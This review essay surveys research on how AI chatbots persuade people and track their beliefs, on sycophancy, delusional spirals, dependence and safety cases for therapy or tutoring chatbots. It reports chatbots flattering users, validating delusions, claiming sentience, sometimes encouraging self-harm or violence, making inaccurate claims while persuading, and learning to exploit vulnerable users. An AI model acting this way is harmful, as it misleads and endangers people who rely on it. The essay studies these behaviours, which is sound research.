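Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

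GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without the data. When GPT-4 also lacked the data, its odds were 22% higher than the human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

The trial was too small to show whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the data than without it (1.81 ÷ 1.22), and the original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The correct value is p = 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution in crediting tailoring for GPT-4's success.

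### What changes political opinions

A much larger study found a real but tiny benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They supplied personal information in three ways. One was to put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, into the model's instructions. Another was to train the model on conversations that included such information. The last was to have a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. On average, personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none of the methods added more than one point. Other changes did much more:

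| Change | Increase in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their replies. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. Models told to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening to people's experiences, were less persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive.

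When the newer GPT-4o was told to persuade people with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a side effect of making more claims, because another model did not become more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make things up. A system can therefore mislead many people without knowing anything about them.

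This study is strong evidence against large benefits from tailoring in one-off political conversations, but weaker evidence about belief tracking, because even the models without personal information could read and respond to the participant's replies. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's objections, but the conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, which left room for more facts. Showing some participants a conversation the model had held with someone else would help separate the two explanations.

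### When tailoring works

Studies of tailored messages have had mixed results. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones and affected how much they were willing to pay or donate, according to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The working paper for the debate study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), describes one experiment in which political advertisements adapted to readers' personalities were slightly more persuasive than generic ones, and another in which messages tailored to demographic and political data had no advantage.

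A message tailored to a wrong guess about a person can be less persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals did better than generic ones in only one. An experiment that compares only matched and mismatched messages will therefore exaggerate the value of knowing the person, because part of the difference comes from the mismatched messages doing worse than generic ones.

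In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested a chatbot's style separately from the content of its arguments. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned, regardless of what the participant thought. For half of the participants, it adapted its style to their personality, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts. For an independently chosen half, it linked every argument to their values or circumstances, such as their job, income or age.

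Matching the style did not reliably change people's rankings. Linking the arguments to their lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved them towards the chatbot's ranking. These participants said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the chatbot as more correct, trustworthy or likeable, so a developer looking at those ratings alone would have missed the effect.

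Tailoring may have worked so much better here than in politics because few people have settled opinions about three unnamed companies, and because someone's income or age can be a good reason to prefer a safer investment. But the chatbot would have used these personal details to support any of the six possible rankings, so they made an arbitrary recommendation more convincing. Many choices in therapy and education are similar, since a patient or student may have no firm view about which exercise to try next.

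### A game that requires belief tracking

A model can win an ordinary debate with a good general argument, so winning does not show that it understood its opponent. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which general arguments are useless. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. That makes nine facts in all, and the target lacks four of them. The persuader can withhold facts but cannot lie. The target is a program that picks whichever proposal best fits its values, answers questions truthfully and volunteers nothing.

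In an invented example that follows the rules, the target values safety, speed and trust equally. The target gives a proposal one point for each of these that the proposal improves and subtracts one for each that it harms. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| Facts revealed so far | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
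| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its choice in a tie) |
| A increases speed, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal the right two facts and then stop. If the target disliked speed, the first fact would count against A, so the persuader needs to find out what the target wants before revealing anything. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of the time.

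In half of the games, the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge on the screen. In the other half, the persuader had to ask about them. When this information was hidden, the 124 human players won 29% of their games, while OpenAI's o1-preview did not do significantly better than the researchers' chance baseline of 10%. When it was visible, o1-preview won 78% of its games and the humans won 22% of theirs. The model could work out what to reveal when it was shown the target's values and knowledge, but it was poor at finding them out by asking.

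### People are easier to persuade than the program

The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), tested a newer model, o3, and then replaced the programmed target with people. In one experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. In another, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader won.

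| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When the target's mind was hidden, o3 failed against the program but won about half of its games against human role-players. It had not become better at asking questions, as it asked the role-players only 0.4 per game, compared with 4.7 against the program. Moore and colleagues calculated that, given the facts o3 told these role-players, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of the games.

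People made the persuader's task easier in several ways. They often said what they cared about without being asked. When two proposals seemed equally good, they may have chosen the one the persuader wanted, whereas the program always kept its first choice. People acting on their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. Given the same facts, the role-players almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, so they were not simply gullible.

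These results are good evidence that a system can persuade people without working out what they think, but weaker evidence about how much knowing this helps. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment because the target's first choice did not fit the survey answers. When they relaxed the exclusions, the benefit to o3 of seeing the target's values was no longer statistically significant, but o3 still outperformed human persuaders when those values were visible.

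o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may ask better questions. o3's failure against the program may also reflect poor planning or trouble with an uncooperative partner. But a therapy chatbot rarely faces such a partner. Patients describe their fears and hopes because they want help, so the chatbot is more like a persuader who already knows the target's mind, the condition in which models did best.

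### Training agents to predict their partner

Some researchers have trained models to track beliefs instead of testing whether they do. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a small model to consider possible objections to its claim and predict how much its opponent agreed with each. The model was 39.4% more persuasive than much larger models such as GPT-4o, but the opponents were language models, not people.

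In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained agents for a wider range of conversations. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Before replying, the agent writes two guesses about what each friend believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, and two possible replies for each guess. A simulation continues the conversation for up to four turns after each reply, and a language model scores how well both friends achieve their goals. The guesses and replies with the best average scores become training examples.

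The researchers also trained a version on replies alone, which helps separate the effects of belief tracking from those of general conversation practice. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The goal score runs from 0 to 10, and the score for the effect on the relationship from −5 to 5.

| Version | Goals | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.11 | 0.27 |
| Original model, told to write down mental states first | 6.67 | 1.20 |
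| Trained on replies alone | 6.88 | 1.28 |
| Trained on mental states and replies | 7.48 | 2.37 |

Predicting mental states therefore improved both scores beyond what training on replies achieved. The gains were smaller for a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose goal score rose from 7.26 to 7.67. The trained agents compromised and offered solutions more often. They also wrote more guesses about intentions and fewer about emotions.

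In these tests, both sides of the conversation used the same model. Hwang and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained partner in difficult scenarios. The two usually did better on average, but the 7B agent did better on its own goal with three of four partners, and a smaller agent with only two. This fits the training, which rewarded both sides' goals equally. A developer could use the same method to train a more selfish persuader by rewarding only the agent's own goal.

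The experiment also doesn't show that the guesses were accurate. The training kept whichever guesses led to good conversations, so a wrong guess that prompted a generous offer would have counted as a success. All the partners and judges were language models. Earlier, Gong and colleagues found that techniques for improving theory-of-mind scores often made too little difference for real users to notice, so these gains may also shrink when the partner is a person.

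### Are some people much easier to influence?

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal information shifted 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.43 points, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The average would be the same if everyone shifted by 0.43 points, so we can't tell from the average which case is closer to the truth.

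The evidence that a minority of people are highly susceptible to persuasion is weak. In simulations, chatbots have learned to target gullible users, but the researchers wrote those users' weaknesses into their profiles. With real people, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that scores on a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether people changed their answers. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation on a scale measuring that enjoyment. Expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people more resistant. Rahman and colleagues found signs that less experienced investors were easier to sway, but they had not planned that analysis.

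These studies recruited adults from the general public, so they may have included few people who were in crisis or unusually dependent on a chatbot. To find out whether such people are easier to influence, researchers would have to identify them before the experiment and recruit enough of them to compare with everyone else.

### Weeks of contact

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, whereas a patient or student may use the same chatbot for months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested longer exposure with 3,160 American voters. After four weeks with an ordinary chatbot, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot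 and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The eight weeks shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so. The mentions were also brief. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances saw its arguments more than twice as often as those whose topics gave it few, but their opinions did not shift any further.

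A shortage of openings would protect patients and students much less. Someone who uses a therapy chatbot to discuss her marriage raises the subject herself, and the conversation may stay on it for an hour. In another experiment, closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable chatbot shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. But participants had only one assigned discussion, and the experiment did not test whether knowing the user made the chatbot more persuasive.

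Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested this by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version retained nothing from earlier sessions, another remembered previous conversations, and a third had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user's life and personality. After the first session, people with either personalised version said they were less likely to follow its advice than people with the unpersonalised one. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, only instructions to personalise its replies, so its behaviour must have put people off rather than its knowledge of them.

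*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a distinction between signalling that a message is personal and fitting its content to whatever drives the person's behaviour, which may help to explain this. A chatbot can do the first without the second, and a user may find that presumptuous. By the fifth day, people's willingness to follow advice differed much less between the chatbots. People had come to feel closer to all three, including the one that remembered nothing about them, and to rate them all as more competent.

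## Why do people over-trust a system that seems to understand them?

In the five-day experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, users came to see even the chatbot with no memory as more competent, although its advice had presumably not improved. People who follow a chatbot's advice more because they feel closer to it risk over-trusting it, which means relying on it more than its reliability warrants.

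Suppose a chatbot gives good advice in seven cases out of ten. A user who follows it in nine of them has followed bad advice at least twice. A user who follows it in seven may still follow some bad advice and ignore some good advice, for example if she trusts it about medicines, where it is poor, and ignores it about sleep, where it is good. Asking people whether they trust a chatbot doesn't measure how often they follow its advice or how often that advice is right, and researchers need to know both to detect over-trust.

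### What a perceptive reply is evidence of

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her antidepressant, and it replies that she sounds tired of feeling numb. If it is right, she may conclude that the chatbot knows about antidepressants, that it cares about her, or even that it is conscious. Some of these conclusions would be reasonable with a person, because a doctor who notices how a patient feels has probably been paying attention and may well be good at the rest of the job.

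People can over-trust a perceptive chatbot because they interpret its replies as they would a person's. Suppose a chatbot advises a user about antidepressants and accurately describes how she feels. She starts with a probability of 0.5 that the advice is sound. Suppose also that 80% of doctors who give sound advice would have noticed how she felt, compared with 30% of those who give poor advice. If she applies these figures to the chatbot, her estimate rises to 0.73 by Bayes' rule. But nearly all modern chatbots can write a perceptive reply. If the figures for chatbots are 95% and 90%, her estimate should rise only to 0.51.

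*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake about confidence. People tend to sound certain when they have good reason to be, so listeners treat certainty as a sign of accuracy. But chatbots often sound certain whether or not they are right. *The Embodied Hijack* recounts evidence that people attribute beliefs and intentions even to systems they accept have none, especially when the systems use language and respond to what people say.

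### Intelligence, consciousness and advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested which of these impressions is associated with following advice. They asked 410 American adults how capable they thought ChatGPT was of consciousness, ten states related to intelligence, such as planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The researchers had taken the advice from earlier participants' answers so that they could control its accuracy.

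People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings followed it slightly less often. There was strong evidence against the common worry that people who believe ChatGPT is conscious will follow its advice more. People who rated it as more conscious tended to say they trusted its advice more in general (correlation 0.25) but to follow it slightly less in the task (−0.10), so a questionnaire alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

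The task also shows that people's reliance on advice does not always match its accuracy. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' first answers 62.7%. When two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two options, each is right about half the time, so always switching would gain nothing on average. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements, and their accuracy hardly changed. Those who received more accurate advice did not follow it significantly more often, although the task gave them little chance to find out how accurate it was.

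These results are correlations, and the questions were about populations. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a chatbot's apparent capacity for emotion may matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship or mental health.

Stronger evidence would come from experiments that vary how well a chatbot seems to understand its users and measure whether users follow its good and bad advice. The closest experiments give mixed results. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues found that instructions to personalise replies at first made people less willing to follow a chatbot's advice. When Gong and colleagues used techniques that raise a model's theory-of-mind scores, users often could not tell the difference. Superficial features can have more effect. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender and a voice.

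### Agreement as a guess about the user

A chatbot can be sycophantic without any model of its user, by praising everyone or agreeing with whatever they write. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler form. Suppose a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her. The reply contradicts what she wrote but may be what she hoped to hear. A chatbot that tells users what they hope to hear, even when they have said the opposite, is acting on some estimate of their wishes, and training on users' ratings rewards it when that estimate is right.

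If sycophancy depends on such estimates, giving a chatbot more information about the user should increase it, and often it does. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive agreement from mirroring the user's outlook. Agreement often increased when models had a memory profile, a stored summary of information about the user. Mirroring depended on whether the model could infer the user's views from the conversation. However, a memory profile did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, possibly because that model is poor at building profiles, and access to earlier conversations with the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic.

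Even where memory does increase agreement, the cause may be that personal conversations lead a model to adopt a friendlier manner, rather than the facts in the user's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment with invented users designed to separate these causes. Some models receive the right user's profile and others receive someone else's, and the earlier conversation is either personal or analytical. If the wrong profile increased agreement as much as the right one, the model would be responding to the presence of personal details, not to what they reveal about the user.

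A system can use what it learns about a user to correct them rather than agree with them, as a tutor can when a pupil makes a mistake.

### What flattering advice does to judgement

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the writer was to blame in every post. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

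The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. The table compares people who received flattering advice with those who did not.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
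|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the advice's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In these experiments, people also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, even though its advice was worse by the forum's standard. The flattering chatbot may have had its effect partly because it was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

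The effect was similar whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, and it varied little with participants' personality or attitude to AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. A developer whose safety tests look only for harm to vulnerable users would miss a smaller effect on everyone else.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves. The participants' own disputes were deliberately chosen to be minor and ambiguous, so some people who felt they were in the right may have been right. The researchers also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised or went back to the chatbot.

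### A loop between user and chatbot

Dohnány and colleagues are concerned about people who become too sure of themselves after talking to a chatbot and return to it instead of talking to a friend, who might change their minds. In their account, a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. The user takes this as outside confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply is based on that stronger statement, which makes further agreement more likely. Dohnány and colleagues compare the process to a *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

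Some mental disorders could speed this up. People with psychosis are prone to form firm beliefs from little evidence, and they may give new information too much weight. Suppose a man assigns a probability of 0.10 to his colleagues plotting against him, and a chatbot agrees with him five times. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not there was a plot, its replies are not evidence of one, and the probability should stay at 0.10. If he treats each reply as an independent opinion that is twice as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't, the probability rises to 0.78. If he also counts each reply twice, it rises to 0.99.

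Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left him out of a lunch. Paranoia in either side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid to be and given the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation shows that such a loop can occur between two language models. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

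### Evidence from the chat logs

Real conversations provide a better test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. It included only logs with signs of delusional thinking. A language model labeled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

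Many of their findings fit the feedback account. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for about twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic.

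The chatbots also responded inconsistently to people in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged the user, 17% and 33%.

The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it cannot show which of these behaviours make a conversation dangerous. Sycophancy alone cannot explain the danger, since Cheng and colleagues also found it in ordinary advice. The logs are also dated, because most conversations in which the researchers could identify the model were with GPT-4o.

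*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studies who influenced whom in logs from the same 19 people. Its statistical model uses the earlier messages on both sides to predict whether each message will endorse a delusion. In the model, a delusional message raises the odds of further ones, and its influence fades with each turn. The model fitted the logs much better when the chatbot could influence the user than when it could only echo the user. The table shows how long each kind of influence lasted and its average effect over the conversations.

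| Influence | Turns until the influence halves | Odds of a delusional message multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Users had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded so fast that it was the weakest on average. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the most influence overall. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with that endorsement. This adds to the feedback account, because a chatbot could keep a delusion going even if it no longer responded to the user's wish for agreement. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after writing one.

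The researchers labelled each message only as delusional or not, so they did not record how strongly the user believed the idea. A chatbot may be more likely to echo an emphatic message than a hesitant one, and an emphatic user is also more likely to return to the subject. The strength of the user's belief could therefore explain why the chatbot's echo predicts the user's next message, even if the echo has no effect. An experiment could rule this out, but it would mean deliberately encouraging people's delusions, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical.

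The logs also cannot be used to test half of the account, the claim that altered belief-updating made these users more susceptible. They contain no measure of how the users weighed evidence and, for the most part, no formal diagnoses.

### Case reports and company figures

Case reports can at least establish the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Some weeks after he started treatment for psychosis, his parents reported that he was becoming more secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. On this account, heavy chatbot use followed the illness, though it may have hindered his recovery. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the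 chatbot one of several factors in the patient's deterioration but not the main cause of the psychosis.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, about half from the people affected and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. About a third of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 6% mentioned a psychotic disorder. This could mean that chatbots harm people with no history of psychosis, or that many reports left the history out.

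In most of Morrin and colleagues' reports that included a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. The timing is consistent with the idea that memory and flattery are dangerous together, but Morrin and colleagues note that more people were using chatbots by then. Their reports came through the Human Line Project, a support group that also supplied some of the chat logs, so the studies are not fully independent. People joined the group because they believed chatbots had caused harm, and nobody verified their accounts.

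The clinical literature therefore supports a warning but not a causal claim. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that the evidence cannot establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues against treating "AI psychosis" as a new disorder. Chatbots could still worsen an existing illness, and doctors can ask patients about their chatbot use without settling what to call the problem.

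Company figures suggest how many people might be at risk. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups may overlap.

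These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects about 1 in 300 people, so 800 million users would include more than two million people with the illness even if chatbots had no effect on it. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 users would produce 400,000 false alarms a week. To learn whether ChatGPT makes more people ill, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who do not use it.

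### Loneliness and dependence

Far more users are at risk of loneliness or dependence than of psychosis, and loneliness and dependence are easier to study in trials. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with it. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Dohnány and colleagues note that, in this trial and a related study by OpenAI, the most isolated participants accounted for the negative outcomes.

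The trial did not randomise how long people talked to the chatbot, so its best-known result is a correlation. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot for longer, and would probably still have been lonely at the end of the month without one. The OpenAI study has the same problem. Its heaviest users were more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend and had worse psychological and social outcomes, but those problems may have led them to seek a friend in ChatGPT.

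In later trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Over four weeks, people found the relationship-seeking chatbot less appealing but grew more attached to it, with no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this is much better evidence that design can cause attachment, though attachment is not in itself an illness.

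Many users say that chatbots help them. *Tool or Companion?* cites studies in several countries in which people who were emotionally attached to chatbots felt more supported and less lonely. Dohnány and colleagues cite users who reported being happier or having fewer suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' paper *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* accepts that many of the benefits are real but warns that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

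Reports of benefit have the same weakness as reports of harm, because people who like a chatbot are more likely to keep using it and recommend it. Both kinds of report can also be true. A chatbot might relieve loneliness for an evening but, over several months, take up time that someone would have spent with friends. A trial could test this by encouraging some isolated people to use a chatbot less and others to continue as before, then comparing how often the two groups see friends six months later.

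### Do users notice?

People could protect themselves better from manipulation if they recognised it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 pairs of chatbot replies, with one manipulative and one neutral reply in each pair. Participants readily objected to replies that claimed false authority, started sexual role-play or intruded on their privacy. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

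People who noticed manipulation did not always resist it. Most participants rejected replies they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred manipulative replies they found comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants in the stock-picking experiment by Rahman and colleagues also felt the chatbot's influence but still moved towards its ranking. A warning label may therefore do little for someone who already knows the chatbot is flattering her and enjoys the flattery.

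Shi and colleagues' study was small and used written scenarios, so it cannot show how often users miss manipulation in practice. It may overestimate how much they notice, because participants saw a neutral reply alongside each manipulative one. A person alone with a chatbot sees only one reply, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that she will probably think it is good advice if it is flattering.

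## What would show that such a system is safe to use with patients or students?

Many users fail to notice when a chatbot flatters them, and some enjoy the flattery even when they do notice, so their approval is poor evidence that the chatbot is safe. A clinic or school needs to know how the specific system behaves with the people who will use it, and what staff will do when it goes wrong. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power organise this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

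### What a safety case contains

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) adapted safety cases to ethical goals such as fairness. *Trustworthy Digital Mental Healthcare*, a report from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, applies the method to mental health technology.

An assurance case begins with a goal that names the system, the setting and the aim. Burr and Leslie use the example of software that helps hospital staff judge which incoming patients are likely to get worse. Their goal is that healthcare professionals' use of the tool in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity. "This tool is fair" would be too vague, because it leaves open what fairness means. Claims about the system and how its developers built it support the goal, and evidence supports those claims.

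Evidence supports a claim only given a further assumption, which Burr and Leslie, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, call the warrant. For example, a knock at the door is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting her. Writing the warrant down exposes weak arguments. In an example from *Trustworthy Digital Mental Healthcare*, developers claim that a therapy chatbot is an accessible option for military service members who don't want to talk to a human therapist. Their evidence is that most service members in a study rated its avatar, "Lisa", the most friendly and realistic. Even if that is true, it doesn't support the claim, because a friendly avatar does not make therapy accessible.

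A developer could still write a persuasive case by leaving out unfavourable evidence. Burr and Leslie therefore want the people affected to be able to challenge each step, and the developer to keep revising the case. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* warns that making a case may take a lot of time and expertise, which a small company or a single school may not have.

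### Five claims about a school tutor

Suppose a school is considering an AI maths tutor that uses pupils' messages to estimate how likely they are to be distressed. When the estimate is high, the tutor offers a break, and when it is very high, it alerts the school counsellor. The case for using the tutor would need to support five claims.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
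| The estimate of distress is valid for these pupils | High accuracy on adults' social media posts | Agreement with counsellors who interviewed similar pupils without seeing the estimate |
| The tutor uses the estimate only to offer help | A promise in the privacy policy | Tests in which changing the estimate changes offers of help but not marks |
| Acting on the estimate benefits pupils | Pupils' ratings of how caring the tutor is | A trial of the tutor with and without the detector |
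| The tutor does not exploit or harm any group of pupils | A high average safety score | Separate results for the pupils most at risk |
| Staff notice failures and correct them | An address for complaints | Records of how quickly staff responded to planted test messages |

*Trustworthy Digital Mental Healthcare* gives an example of how the first claim can fail. A healthcare provider wants to use a company's emotion detector in video consultations, but the company never tested it on people who were likely to have mental health problems. Its accuracy on other people therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be with patients.

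A detector that works equally well everywhere can still be useful in one setting and not in another. Suppose that 20 of the school's 1,000 pupils are seriously distressed, and that the detector flags 80% of distressed pupils and 10% of the others. It would flag 16 distressed pupils and 98 others, so only 14% of its alerts would be right. The school counsellor would have 114 pupils to see, and might stop taking the alerts seriously. In a clinic where half of the patients were distressed, 89% of the detector's alerts would be right.

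The second claim matters because an estimate of distress has other uses. A school might want it for decisions about discipline, and a company might use it to predict which pupils will keep using the app. Auditors can check who has access to the estimate, but the tutor itself may use it in ways nobody intended. Holmov and colleagues' method of overwriting a model's beliefs could test for this. If raising the estimate of distress also lowered a pupil's marks, the claim would be false. The test would need care because their edits often changed other beliefs too. The developer should also avoid training the tutor on distressed pupils' ratings, because Williams and colleagues found that training on simulated users' feedback can teach a chatbot to exploit vulnerable users.

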